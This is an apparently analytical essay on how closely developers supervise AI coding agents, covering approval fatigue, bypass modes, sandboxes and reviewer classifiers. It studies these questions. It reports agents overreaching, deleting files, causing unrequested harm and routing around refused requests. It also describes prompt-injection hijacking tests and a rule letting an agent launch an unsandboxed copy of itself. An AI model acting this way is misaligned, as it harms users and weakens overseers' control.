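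A developer who used Claude Code twice a day for the whole period would have only about 300 sessions. The chart therefore mixes experience with how heavily people use the tool. Someone who runs several agents at once would reach 750 sessions much sooner, and would also find it hard to answer prompts from all of them.

Anthropic describes the curve's gradual shape as a sign of "a steady accumulation of trust". Selection would also produce a gradual curve, because some manual users stop or fall behind at every point.

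The increase could easily come from both selection and users switching to auto-approval. If auto-approvers were only 1.5 times as likely as manual users to reach 750 sessions, selection would raise their share to 27%. About one in six of the remaining manual users would then have to switch to bring it to 40%.

Anthropic probably already has the data to tell whether selection explains the rise or users changed their behavior. It could look at the first 50 sessions of people who later reached 750. If about 40% of those early sessions had full auto-approval, selection explains the rise. If the figure was 20%, these people began using full auto-approval more as they gained experience. The same test wouldn't settle the question for newer users, because the default changed in August.

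Anthropic (2026) acknowledged this problem in its March 2026 Economic Index report, which compared people who had joined its Claude.ai chat service at least six months earlier with newer users. The longer-standing users' conversations succeeded more often, by about 5 percentage points, and a gap of 3 to 4 points remained after Anthropic controlled for the task and other differences. Anthropic still warned that early adopters are self-selected and that the data left out people who had given up on Claude, and both warnings also apply to the auto-approval chart.

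### The same reviewers, before and after

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) avoids much of this problem by following the same people over time. It analysed 11,429 reviews by 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agents' pull requests in public repositories during 2025. Between the earlier and later halves of each person's reviews, the approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%. Of the reviewers, 52% became more approving and 28% became less so.

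In the same repositories, approval of pull requests written by people fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June, so the reviewers weren't simply becoming lenient. Reviewers also left fewer inline comments on the agents' code, down from 1.01 per review in the earliest tenth of reviews to 0.79 in the latest.

Yu and colleagues think habituation fits this pattern better than justified trust, because a reviewer who had merely learned to trust the agent would approve more but inspect just as closely. However, a careful reviewer also has less to comment on when the code is better.

 

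A reviewer who approves a change also tends to have fewer complaints than one who sends it back, so comments would fall as approvals rose even if reviewers paid just as much attention. All four of the main agents in the study received updates during 2025, and Yu and colleagues had no direct measure of whether the agents' code improved. They did find that approvals tracked each reviewer's own experience more consistently than the calendar date. That favours familiarity over better models as the explanation, but only slightly, because a reviewer's experience and the date always rise together.

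Reviews also came later, at a median of 13.5 hours after the pull request opened, compared with 3.9 hours. Yu and colleagues attribute this mostly to a growing queue rather than slower reading.

Sandboxes and checkpoints are unlikely to explain the change, since a sandbox on the agent's computer doesn't protect a project that merges the agent's faulty code. The study is therefore some evidence that people can start approving more of an agent's work without either safeguard, though approving a pull request is a different habit from answering a permission prompt.

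### Longer runs and new models

The longest turns grew steadily across model releases instead of jumping with each new model, so Anthropic argues that better models can't be the only cause. It suggests that growing trust, more ambitious tasks and product improvements also contributed.

A smooth curve is weak evidence for this, because users don't all switch to a new model on release day, and those who do may need weeks to learn what it can handle. If a new model allowed runs that were 10 minutes longer and users moved to it evenly over five weeks, the curve would climb over those weeks with no jump at the release. Anthropic also plotted a seven-day rolling average, which spreads even a sudden jump over a week.

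Better models can also shorten turns by finishing the same work faster. If users respond by handing over harder, longer tasks, the two effects partly cancel out, and a release may barely change the curve of turn lengths even though it changed what people do.

A few hundred people who leave agents running could also shift the 99.9th percentile, because only 1,000 in every million turns are longer. The figure fell somewhat after mid-January, while the number of Claude Code users was doubling. Anthropic suspects that newcomers diluted it and that people returning from holiday swapped hobby projects for narrower work tasks. Latent Space, a newsletter about AI engineering, describes the figure as rebounding when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, so at least one release may have coincided with a visible rise.

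Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* analyzed models separately, using Claude Code data from companies in spring 2026. For Opus 4.6, the 99.9th-percentile turn length stayed between about 70 and 100 minutes. For its successor, Opus 4.7, it spiked above 150 minutes during early adoption, then settled near 90. A curve combining all models could hide that spike. Because turn length settled back within Opus 4.6's range, the release may have encouraged people to experiment without permanently changing their habits.

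Some of these long turns involved little work. A company's slow test system can lengthen a turn, and one agent ran for more than three hours because it was waiting for automated tests and deployment to finish. Another just repeated a scheduled check every 10 minutes.

Jellyfish Research also reports that 83% of the longest turns had low supervision, compared with 9% of turns below the 90th percentile in length. It measures supervision as the share of a turn's time in which the user is active, so the same amount of activity counts as less supervision in a longer turn. Thirty seconds of typing is half of a one-minute turn but about 0.5% of a 94-minute turn. The measure also doesn't count watching without typing.

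### Fewer interventions at Anthropic

Anthropic's figures for its own employees fit the capability explanation better. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3.

The number of interventions depends on how many problems arise and how many of them the user acts on. If a session has 9 problems and the user acts on 60% of them, there are 5.4 interventions. A fall to 3.3 could mean that the user still acts on 60% of problems but only 5.5 arise, or equally that 9 still arise and the user acts on only 37%.

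The higher success rate makes the first explanation more likely, but the two figures don't cover the same work. The success rate covers only the hardest category of task, and Claude judged the outcomes, whereas the intervention count is an average per session. Many employees also gained four months of practice, and Anthropic released new safeguards during the same period.

Interventions fell at Anthropic, while interruptions rise with experience among users in general. The two counts probably measure different things. If people interrupt 5% to 9% of turns, it takes 60 to 108 turns to produce 5.4 interruptions. A typical Claude Code session has about four turns, according to Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026). The internal count may therefore include ordinary follow-up messages, which become less necessary when the first attempt works.

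### How long a task agents can complete

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures capability with a "time horizon", its estimate of the length of task an agent can complete half the time. Task length is based on how long human experts took to do the same tasks. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR stresses that the time horizon measures task difficulty, not how long an agent can work alone.

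Anthropic argued that models can handle more autonomy than people give them, because METR put Opus 4.5's time horizon at nearly five hours, while the 99.9th-percentile turn in Claude Code lasted about 42 minutes. Anthropic concedes that the numbers aren't directly comparable. METR says agents typically work several times faster than people on tasks they complete. An agent seven times as fast would finish a task that takes a person five hours in about 43 minutes, so the comparison doesn't show much unused autonomy.

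Models have improved quickly. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports a time horizon of about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, which came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5. The estimate is rough, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks that long. By May, METR was warning that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

The trend in METR's time horizons is more certain than the individual estimates. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in the human completion times. The estimated doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

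In November, METR published an update with much longer tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Progress is uneven, as Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes. Models do best where a computer can check the answer, as in much of coding, and worse where the work calls for judgment. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the results useful.

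A developer who knew all this would have good reason to supervise routine coding less closely, with or without a sandbox. But a longer time horizon doesn't mean that every session goes better. An agent still fails about half the time on tasks at its horizon, so developers who keep giving it the hardest tasks it can manage will keep seeing failures. Time horizons are also weak evidence about harm. An agent can become much better at finishing tasks without becoming less likely to delete the wrong folder, and the risk of such mistakes matters more when judging whether a permission prompt is worth reading.

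Developers seem to be giving agents different work. In its study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, Anthropic found that the estimated value of the average task rose by 27% between October 2025 and April 2026. The share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%, while running software, analysing data and writing documents all grew. A change in supervision over those months could therefore reflect the new mix of tasks as well as better models.

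### Experts who delegate and keep control

People who know a subject well let the agent do more between instructions. In the same study, each prompt led to about 12 actions in sessions that Claude rated as expert, compared with five in novice sessions. Much of this gap comes from other differences between the sessions. After Anthropic controlled for the kind of work, its value, the month, the user's occupation and the model, each step up the five-point expertise scale came with 9% more actions. Over the four steps from novice to expert, that amounts to about 1.4 times as many actions per prompt, compared with 2.4 times before the controls.

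Users can keep the same level of control when an agent takes more actions per prompt. Claude rated people as experts partly because they gave precise directions and told it what to verify. Across all sessions, users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it. An expert who specifies the result and the tests may be supervising closely without approving any commands, like the planners in *The Work Behind Delegation*.

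Huang and colleagues (2025) found something similar in *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control*, for which they observed 13 experienced developers and surveyed 99. These developers liked the extra speed but kept control of the software's design and implementation because they cared about its quality. However, they were experienced in software development, while the auto-approval chart measures experience by the number of Claude Code sessions. By that measure, a programmer of 20 years who is new to Claude Code has less experience than someone with 750 sessions who has never written code without an agent.

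People with more AI experience don't always delegate more. Anthropic found that people who had used Claude.ai longer were more likely to work through a task with Claude step by step, and much less likely to give it an instruction and leave the rest to it. This may be because chat suits step-by-step work better than coding agents do.

Experienced users may also find it harder to supervise well as they delegate more. In the survey for *Hedwig*, 12 of 21 respondents worried about losing their understanding of the codebase. A developer who no longer knows how the date code works can still watch the agent edit `dates.js`, but is less likely to notice when the edit is wrong.

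## Approval fatigue and the spread of bypass modes

Developers may turn off permission prompts just because they are tired of seeing them, even if they feel no safer. Many have turned off at least some prompts, though the published counts combine quite different choices.

### How many users have turned prompts off

In August 2026, Anthropic published three figures on how Claude Code users avoid prompts:

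| Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| 25% | interactive sessions that start in bypass mode |
| 62% | users who have used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command |
| 49.5% | active command-line users who have manually created an allow rule for shell commands (June 2026) |

The 62% figure is the least useful because it includes both people who once clicked "don't ask again" for `npm test` and people who never see a prompt.

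The 25% figure is the best measure of bypass mode itself, but it is a share of sessions, so heavy users count for more. If 10% of users always worked in bypass mode and each ran three times as many sessions as each other user, that 10% would account for 25% of all sessions.

A session in bypass mode may still be isolated. Anthropic recommends the mode only inside containers or virtual machines, and Docker's sandboxes turn it on automatically. The count could include both these sessions and ones run directly on a laptop that holds passwords. Anthropic doesn't separate the two, so the share of sessions with neither prompts nor isolation could be almost anything up to 25%.

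The figures on allow rules are harder to interpret. Anthropic reports that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% have rules for interpreters, such as `Bash(python:*)`, which it considers essentially equivalent to allowing any command. An agent that may run any Python script can write one that deletes files or sends them elsewhere. Anthropic's wording leaves unclear whether the 5% and 43% are shares of all active users or only of those with rules. If they are shares of all active users, nearly everyone who created a rule created a broad one. If they are shares of those with rules, only about half did, or 24% of active users.

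The share of users with a rule was growing by about one percentage point a week. Rules stay in the settings file until someone deletes them, so the share can keep rising even if people create rules no more often than before.

Trębacz and colleagues found the same habit in a sizable minority of users at OpenAI, who allowed every `python` command. They don't give a figure. In Codex, such a rule lets the command run outside the sandbox, so a developer who only wanted to avoid a tedious prompt also gave up much of the sandbox's protection. One configuration file always allowed `codex exec --yolo`, which the agent could use to start a second copy of Codex with no prompts or sandbox. These users work at the company that makes Codex, so they probably didn't set such rules mainly out of ignorance of the risks.

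Most other coding agents have a bypass mode too. Docker's *YOLO Mode* lists `--yolo` in Gemini CLI, `--allow-all` in GitHub's Copilot CLI and an auto-run setting in Cursor. Google, GitHub and Cursor don't appear to have published how often people use these modes.

Anthropic's counts also date from before auto mode became the default in August. Fewer people now have prompts to escape from.

### Settings files, surveys and accident reports

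The security company UpGuard (2026) made an independent count of allow rules. It collected 18,470 Claude Code settings files that developers had left in public GitHub repositories:

| Rule in the file | What the agent can do without asking | Share of files |
|---|---|---|
| `rm` with any arguments | delete files | 22.2% |
| `curl` with any arguments | download from or upload to any address | 21.3% |
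| `git push` with any arguments | send code to a shared repository | 19.7% |
| `python` with any arguments | run any Python program | 14.5% |
| `node` with any arguments | run any JavaScript program | 14.4% |
| `bash` with any arguments | run any shell command | 2.6% |

Only 1.1% of the files contained a rule denying anything.

Some of these developers may not have wanted such broad rules. UpGuard explains that when a user keeps approving similar commands, Claude Code may propose a rule that covers the command with any arguments, and the user only has to accept it.

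The shares for `python`, `node` and `bash` add up to 31.5%, so at most that share of files contain any of the three. This fits better with the lower reading of Anthropic's figures, in which about half of the people with rules have a broad one. The comparison is loose, though, because each file covers one project, and a developer with five projects has five chances to accept a broad rule. Developers also don't normally publish these files, so the ones who did may be less careful with their settings than most.

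Settings files in public repositories can't show how common bypass mode is, because they can't turn it on. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), a session starts in Manual mode even if a project's settings file sets `bypassPermissions`. Without this rule, anyone who downloaded a repository could lose their permission prompts because of a stranger's settings.

Surveys suggest more caution. Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026) reports a late-April survey of 1,100 developers and other professionals, in which 63% said they rarely or never let agents run entirely on autopilot and 60% said they block agents from making unapproved changes to their systems. This is consistent with Anthropic's count, because the other 37% could easily produce a quarter of all sessions. Developers who use bypass mode but watch the screen may also not consider that autopilot.

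*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents harming people's files. In 80 of them (28%), the agent's actions were auto-approved. Comparing this share with the 25% of Claude Code sessions that start in bypass mode doesn't show whether bypass mode is riskier than answering prompts. Nobody knows how many sessions the 290 reports came from, and people who chose to skip the prompts may be less likely to complain publicly when something goes wrong.

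### Tired of reading, or tired of waiting

A permission prompt takes effort to read, and it also keeps the agent waiting. If a developer starts the earlier bug fix and goes to lunch, and the first prompt appears after a minute, the agent does nothing for the next hour. This delay gives even developers who don't mind reading prompts a reason to turn them off.

Someone with approval fatigue may leave the prompts on but stop reading them, which a count of bypass sessions would not detect. Waiting for approval leads people to turn the prompts off altogether, and developers who run several agents at once face this problem all day. Trębacz and colleagues describe both fatigue and waiting, and say the restrictions often make long background sessions impossible.

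Some people say they want the prompts gone. Before the ConLeash experiment, Li and colleagues asked their 16 participants how they usually handle prompts. Thirteen said they use "Always Allow" simply to dismiss the prompts, and three said they read them carefully. Anthropic says its customer Gusto, a payroll software company, adopted auto mode because permission fatigue was pushing its engineers towards bypassing the checks entirely.

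*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* also blames the prompts, arguing that people accept the risk of auto-approval to avoid answering hundreds of prompts per session, and that many prompts aren't worth reading anyway. In 31 of its reports, the user approved a prompt that showed the command but not what it would do to their files. For example, `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it permits whatever the script contains. The explanation is plausible, but accident reports can't test it because they include no comparison with people who saw fewer or clearer prompts.

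Refusing can also seem pointless. One practitioner Salerno and colleagues interviewed had refused several requests, but the agent continued with another approach. The interviewee couldn't tell whether it still respected the limit.

The survey by Wu and colleagues fits this account better than it fits a false sense of safety. In it, 62% of respondents were very or extremely concerned about unsafe commands, and about as many often approve some kind of action without close review. Supervision also seems to be hard work, since 63% rated at least five of ten supervision activities as very or extremely mentally demanding, and 69% agreed that line-by-line review can't keep up with the code agents produce. These answers show strain, but they don't show that it causes careless approval.

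Outside vendor data, the best evidence that people become less critical with repetition is still the study of pull requests by Yu and colleagues. As reviewers gained experience with agents' code, the share of reviews that asked for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. Among people who reviewed several agents, approval rose by similar amounts for Codex, Copilot and Devin, so an improvement in one agent is unlikely to explain the rise. But those samples were small, and all three agents may have improved.

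### What a 97% approval rate means

Anthropic reported a 93% approval rate in March 2026, and the rate had risen to 97% by August. Anthropic suggests that with a rate this high, many users are clicking through reflexively.

That may be true, but even careful users will approve nearly all prompts when most are harmless. OpenAI's reviewer model, which checks every request it receives, approved 99%. Those requests were for actions outside the sandbox, so they were probably riskier than the average Claude Code prompt. Judged by approval rate, users are more selective than this model, even though fatigue doesn't affect it.

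If users refuse 3% of prompts and far fewer than 3% are dangerous, most refusals are probably for reasons other than danger, such as disliking the agent's approach.

The rise in approvals from 93% to 97% is more interesting, because it means the refusal rate fell by more than half. Allow rules should have raised that rate. If users refuse 7 of 100 prompts and new rules remove 50 that they would have approved, the same 7 refusals become 14% of the remaining prompts. Better models or less attention from users may have outweighed this effect. Some of the pickier users may also have moved to auto mode after March and dropped out of the count, or Anthropic may have counted differently the second time.

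Anthropic contrasts the 3% of permission prompts that users refuse with the 39% of plans they reject. One weakness of this comparison is that a plan covers a whole task, while a permission prompt covers one action. If a task produces 16 prompts and the user has a 3% chance of refusing each, the chance of at least one refusal is:

1 − 0.97¹⁶ ≈ 39%

So a user who refuses 3% of prompts may push back about as often per task as a user who rejects 39% of plans. This assumes refusals are independent, which they probably aren't, since one bad approach by the agent can lead to several refusals in a row.

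Anthropic found that most users decide what to do and leave the details to Claude. Such users would also look closely at a plan and approve the commands with little scrutiny, even on the first approval prompt of the day.

### One dangerous command per tester

A better test is to show people a command they ought to refuse, as Anthropic did in an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Approving the command would not have run anything dangerous, because Anthropic had changed only the text of the approval prompt.

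The testers refused 143 of the commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports that auto mode blocked 800 commands that the tester approved, while testers refused 6 that auto mode allowed. The rest of the table follows by subtraction:

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
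| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The 110 commands in the lower right would have got past both. The programmer Simon Willison points out that auto mode still fails to prevent 11% of the harmful actions.

If every command had needed approval from both auto mode and the testers, 943 would have been stopped, only six more than the 937 that auto mode stopped alone. The testers refused just 5% of the 116 commands that auto mode allowed, a lower rate than they had across all the commands. The commands that the classifier missed seem to have been harder for people to catch as well.

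Auto mode stopped only 0.4% of harmless actions in Anthropic's earlier test on employees' work, so it didn't get its 89% by blocking everything. Anthropic doesn't report how often the testers refused harmless prompts. If they did so about 3% of the time, like ordinary users, they were between four and five times as likely to refuse the dangerous command as a harmless one, which suggests that some of them were reading the prompts.

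Auto mode's block rate stayed flat over a session, while the testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% to about 5%. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so this decline, which looks like approval fatigue, comes from comparing different people. Testers who click through prompts without reading them reach the fiftieth sooner than careful ones. If the vendor placed the command after a certain amount of time, the group that had seen 50 or more prompts would include more of these fast clickers, and it would refuse less often even if nobody had become tired. Placing the command after a randomly chosen number of prompts would avoid most of this problem, but Anthropic doesn't explain how the vendor chose when to place it.

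Fatigue within the session also can't explain why about 83% of the testers who saw the command early approved it. They may have brought a habit of approving commands from other work, failed to recognise the danger, or not cared.

### Would people be more careful with their own code?

The testers had good reason not to care, because the code wasn't theirs, the environment existed only for the study, and they were paid to get through the work.

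A test environment also resembles a sandbox. Testers may have assumed that nothing there could do real damage, much like the practitioners who told Salerno and colleagues that they pay less attention in a controlled environment. So the 13.6% may partly reflect risk compensation, although Anthropic presents it as evidence about prompts. Without a second group working on something they cared about, the result can't separate the effect of the prompts from risk compensation.

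To match auto mode, the testers would need to be more than six times as careful, so having something at stake would have to make an enormous difference to reverse the comparison. A smaller effect could still change how we judge human supervision. If people catch 40% of dangerous commands in their own projects, permission prompts provide real but incomplete protection.

Rates can be higher than 13.6% even when stakes are low. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had people without a software background supervise an AI assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and purchases, with no real accounts at risk. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. The 34 participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of these overreaching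 actions.

Several differences could explain the gap. Yan's prompts described each action in plain language, while the testers saw a command. More than a third of the prompts in the simulated day should have been refused, so participants soon had reason to expect another bad one. A tester might answer dozens of harmless prompts before the only bad one. Yan's participants had also just answered questions about what an assistant should be allowed to do. Their session took about 11 minutes, which left little time for fatigue.

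In Yan's experiment, removing almost half the prompts didn't make people noticeably better at answering the rest. For a second group, a model handled 8 of the 18 actions and left 10 to the participant, including all 7 that went too far. These participants spent about 12 seconds on each prompt, compared with 8 seconds for the people who answered all 18, but they blocked slightly fewer of those 7 actions (53.9%). They may have taken longer only because the remaining prompts were harder to decide.

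Attention alone may not be enough. In a controlled experiment for *Looks Fine to Me*, 36 participants worked on programming tasks with a coding agent that sometimes introduced a defect. They readily noticed the defect when it came with a visible failure. When the checks passed, they often missed it because they ran generic checks or misread the evidence, yet they felt highly confident. A dangerous command in an ordinary-looking approval prompt is more like a defect with no visible failure, unless the user knows what the command does.

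Another reason for caution is that Anthropic has an interest in the result. The study compares its own product with the human approval it replaces, and Anthropic published it in the announcement that made auto mode the default. The commands were also "clearly dangerous", which should have made them easier to recognize for both people and auto mode. The classifier missed 17% of Anthropic's real cases of Claude overstepping, compared with 11% in the tester study. Given the size of the sample, the finding that people approve most dangerous commands in a test environment is probably sound, but how far it applies to developers' own work is unknown.

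### How prompts can push people out of the sandbox

Trębacz and colleagues at OpenAI draw a stronger conclusion from fatigue. Under the heading "Approval friction harms security", they argue that frustrated Codex users switch to Full Access, write broad rules that let commands leave the sandbox, or approve requests they don't fully understand. In the first two cases, prompts meant to protect users lead them to give up protection they already had.

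If this is right, a sandbox with few prompts could make developers safer while they supervise less. For example, a company might have 100 developers, of whom 60 answer frequent prompts and 40 have switched to Full Access. Suppose the company reduces the prompts and 30 of the 40 return to the sandbox. Supervision has then fallen by most of the usual measures, because almost nobody approves individual actions, but the number of developers working without a boundary has also fallen, from 40 to 10.

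How much protection users gain by leaving a bypass mode depends on how dangerous that mode is. Anthropic commissioned the evaluation company Trajectory Labs to try hijacking agents with malicious instructions hidden in material they read. Anthropic reports that the attacks succeeded 19% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Full Access mode and 5.8% of the time under Auto-review. Against Anthropic's latest models, they succeeded in about 0.1% of attempts in bypass mode and never in auto mode. So a Codex user who switched from Full Access to Auto-review would have gained a lot of protection against these attacks, while a Claude Code user who left bypass mode would have gained very little. Anthropic had an obvious interest in the comparison, and the test didn't cover accidents such as an agent deleting the wrong folder.

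Trębacz and colleagues don't report how many people switched to Full Access because of prompts, or how many switched back once Auto-review was available. Auto-review accounts for most Codex desktop tokens inside OpenAI, but that share doesn't show which mode its users came from. Users who came from Full Access gained a sandbox and a reviewer, while those who came from the default mode already had the sandbox and gave up their own approval.

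Codex's history also shows that a sandbox isn't enough. The default mode that frustrated people was already sandboxed, but it still stopped for approval about once every 14 actions in OpenAI's snapshot, often for a routine network call or a simple script. A sandbox can keep people from turning off their protection only if it allows the actions that ordinary work requires.

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* points out that "always allow" settings reduce fatigue by trusting the agent with more, while automatic approval in a sandbox works only if someone has configured the sandbox correctly. Often the person configuring it is the same developer who was tired of the prompts. Allowing every network address is as easy as allowing every Python command, but the sandbox then no longer stops the agent from sending private data anywhere.

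## Did the safeguards cause the change or only accompany it?

Researchers can't observe how closely a developer supervises the same task, with the same model, both with and without a sandbox at the same time. To estimate the sandbox's effect, they have to compare different developers, or the same developer at different times.

The effect also depends on what the developer would otherwise have done. In the earlier bug fix, Manual mode produces four permission prompts, Claude Code's sandbox in auto-allow mode produces two, and bypass mode produces none. So the sandbox removes two prompts for a developer who would otherwise use Manual mode, but adds two for one who would otherwise use bypass mode. In a company with equal numbers of both, the average effect on prompts would be zero.

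For the developer who would approve by hand, the sandbox might also change how carefully they read. Suppose they properly read 50% of the four prompts per bug fix without the sandbox, and 40% of the two prompts with it. The number they read then falls from 2 to 0.8. Of that 1.2 drop, 1.0 comes from the two missing prompts and 0.2 from reading the remaining two less carefully. The sandbox removes prompts by design, but it is much less clear whether it also makes developers read less carefully.

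The companies that build agents don't separate the causes either. Anthropic writes that it now routinely gives Claude enough access to take down an internal service, which it would have refused to do a year earlier. It credits safeguards and model training together for making failures less likely. Trębacz and colleagues credit a specific safeguard, writing that at OpenAI, Auto-review "increases our confidence in running long agentic tasks without synchronous human oversight". This comes close to saying that a safeguard led people to watch less, but the claim comes from the team that released Auto-review.

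### What arrived when

Release dates would be more useful if each safeguard had arrived alone:

| Date | Change | Kind of change |
|---|---|---|
| 24 July 2025 | custom subagents in Claude Code | new ability |
| 7 August 2025 | background commands in Claude Code | new ability |
| 29 September 2025 | checkpoints in Claude Code | safeguard |
| 29 September 2025 | Sonnet 4.5 as Claude Code's default model | better model |
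| 20 October 2025 | sandbox for Claude Code's shell commands | safeguard |
| late October 2025 | sandbox in Cursor 2.0 | safeguard |
| 24 November 2025 | Opus 4.5 in Claude Code | better model |
| 6 December 2025 | background agents in Claude Code | new ability |
| January 2026 | experimental sandbox in VS Code | safeguard |
| 24 March 2026 | auto mode in Claude Code | reviewer model |
| 23 April 2026 | Auto-review in Codex | reviewer model |

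Anthropic dated its sandbox announcement 8 October, but its release notes list the feature under version 2.0.24, from 20 October.

Checkpoints and Sonnet 4.5 reached most Claude Code users on the same day. Anthropic also promoted checkpoints together with subagents and background tasks, which were only a couple of months old. Users therefore had several new reasons that autumn to give Claude Code longer tasks.

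Smaller changes also affected the number of prompts. According to its release notes, Anthropic fixed a bug in October that duplicated some permission prompts, and in November it let more Git commands run without approval. Both changes would mean fewer prompts even for a user who had no sandbox and hadn't changed any settings.

The usage data start too late to show how people supervised the agent before checkpoints and the sandbox were released. Anthropic's chart of auto-approval covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025, ten days before checkpoints and 31 days before the sandbox. Its series on turn length starts in late September. The larger study starts in October and covers about 400,000 sessions from about 235,000 people, an average of 1.7 sessions each, which is too few to follow most people over time.

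Claude Code saves checkpoints automatically for new and experienced users alike, so having checkpoints can't by itself explain why experienced users in the chart auto-approve about twice as often. Learning about `/rewind` and coming to rely on it could still explain the difference.

Anthropic reports no jump in the longest turns when the sandbox came out. As with new models, this is weak evidence that the sandbox had no effect, because users had to turn it on and any change would have built up over weeks.

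One published data series starts before the release of either safeguard. At Anthropic, human interventions per session fell from 5.4 in August 2025 to 3.3 in December. A decline that began by early September would be evidence that checkpoints and sandboxes did not cause it, but Anthropic published only the August and December figures. Even an early decline would not be conclusive, because Anthropic employees may have tried both features before their release.

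The group of users being averaged also changed. Wu and colleagues cite surveys in which the share of developers using AI agents rose from 31% in 2025 to 59% in April 2026. The second survey was smaller, but if growth was anywhere near that fast, an average for spring 2026 includes many people who weren't using agents a year earlier. Average supervision could therefore rise or fall even if no individual user changed how much they supervised.

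The best timing evidence is that users were already paying less attention before the sandboxes arrived. Anthropic built its sandbox in response to approval fatigue, and Cursor built one after seeing users allow commands as broad as `zsh`, a shell that can run any other command. Those sandboxes can't have caused the carelessness that prompted them, although they may have added to it later.

### How many sandboxes would it take?

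New Claude Code users fully auto-approve about 20% of their sessions, and the most experienced users over 40%. Even without an earlier baseline, we can work out how common sandboxes would have to be to explain this rise.

Suppose new users don't use the sandbox, and experienced users run a share *s* of their sessions in it. In the most extreme case, every sandboxed session counts as fully auto-approved. If 20% of those sessions would have been auto-approved anyway, the most that the sandbox can add is:

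0.8 × *s*

A rise of 20 percentage points therefore needs *s* to be at least 25%.

That assumes the sandbox removes every prompt from every session that would otherwise have had some. If it removes them all in only half of those sessions, *s* has to reach 50%, and if it does so in only a quarter, experienced users would have to run every session in a sandbox. The bug fix wouldn't count, because it still produced prompts for an edit and a download.

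The required share also depends on who uses sandboxes. If only people who would otherwise approve by hand use them, sandboxing 20% of sessions could be enough. If half of the sandboxed sessions would have been auto-approved anyway, perhaps because careful users of bypass mode isolate their agents, the required share would be 40%.

No vendor appears to have published the share of sessions that run in a sandbox, so these figures are illustrative. Anthropic's nearest figure is that 80% of actions on its API come from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, but human approval counts as a safeguard there, and the figure includes agents that other companies built. In Prasakis's survey, 38% of respondents knowingly used an isolation environment. That share would be more than enough, but it probably doesn't hold for Claude Code sessions in general, since a third of the respondents worked in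 security.

In the months the chart covers, Claude Code's sandbox was new and optional, and Anthropic later described sandboxing as high-maintenance. A 25% share seems high for such a feature, and the share needed to explain the whole rise is probably higher, because many sandboxed sessions still produce a prompt. Sandboxes could easily have contributed to the rise but are unlikely to explain all of it.

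This calculation doesn't rule out a large effect on the longest turns, because so few turns determine the 99.9th percentile. If 3 turns in 10,000 already lasted more than 45 minutes in September, another 7 would bring the 99.9th percentile up to 45 minutes. If 2% of turns ran in a sandbox, only 3.5% of those would need to start lasting more than 45 minutes to produce the whole increase. A safeguard that few people used could therefore have nearly doubled the 99.9th percentile while barely changing the share of auto-approved sessions.

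### Auto mode users and everyone else

For reviewer models, Anthropic has published two comparisons between groups of users. In one, auto mode users on its Team and Enterprise plans ship about 25% more pull requests.

The most active developers may have been the first to turn on the safeguards. Comparing each developer's output before and after they did so would account for this, though some may have turned them on because they were starting a busy project. This kind of study is feasible. Salerno and colleagues cite a field study at Microsoft by Murphy-Hill and colleagues, who found that developers merged more pull requests after adopting Claude Code or GitHub's Copilot CLI, and that the increase lasted.

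A count of pull requests also doesn't show how closely anyone supervised the agent. A developer who ships 25% more pull requests spends 20% less time reviewing each one if total review time stays the same, but the same time on each if the total also grows by 25%. Anthropic doesn't report review time.

Anthropic's customer stories are more relevant. One describes how Nuro, a self-driving technology company, uses auto mode for research agents that work overnight and return finished pull requests by morning. Presumably nobody is watching them. But a company could also run overnight agents in bypass mode inside a container, so the example doesn't show that Nuro would have supervised more without auto mode.

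The other comparison is between flagged sessions. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 2.4% of those in auto mode and 6.3% of those with manual approval. This gap is hard to interpret because the flagging rates are unknown and users chose their own mode.

Some sessions may also have switched modes. Claude Code returns to manual approval after repeated blocks, and users can change modes to do something the classifier blocks. Suppose each mode starts with 1,000 flagged sessions, and 40 in each lead to serious harm. If 16 of the harmful auto mode sessions switch to manual approval before the harm occurs, and Anthropic counts them as manual, auto mode's rate becomes 24 in 984, or 2.4%, and the manual rate becomes 56 in 1,016, or 5.5%. Switching alone would then produce most of the reported gap, even though the two modes started out equally risky. Anthropic doesn't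 say how it counted sessions that changed modes.

Even if auto mode reduces harm, its users may have become less careful. For example, users without a classifier might stop 30 of 100 harmful actions. With a classifier that blocks 80 of them, users might relax and stop only 2 of the remaining 20. The number of harmful actions that go ahead would fall from 70 to 18, but users would stop only 10% of the harmful actions that reach them, down from 30%.

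### What staggered releases could show

Vendors released some of these features to one group of users before another. Comparing those groups would reduce self-selection bias, because the users didn't choose when they got access.

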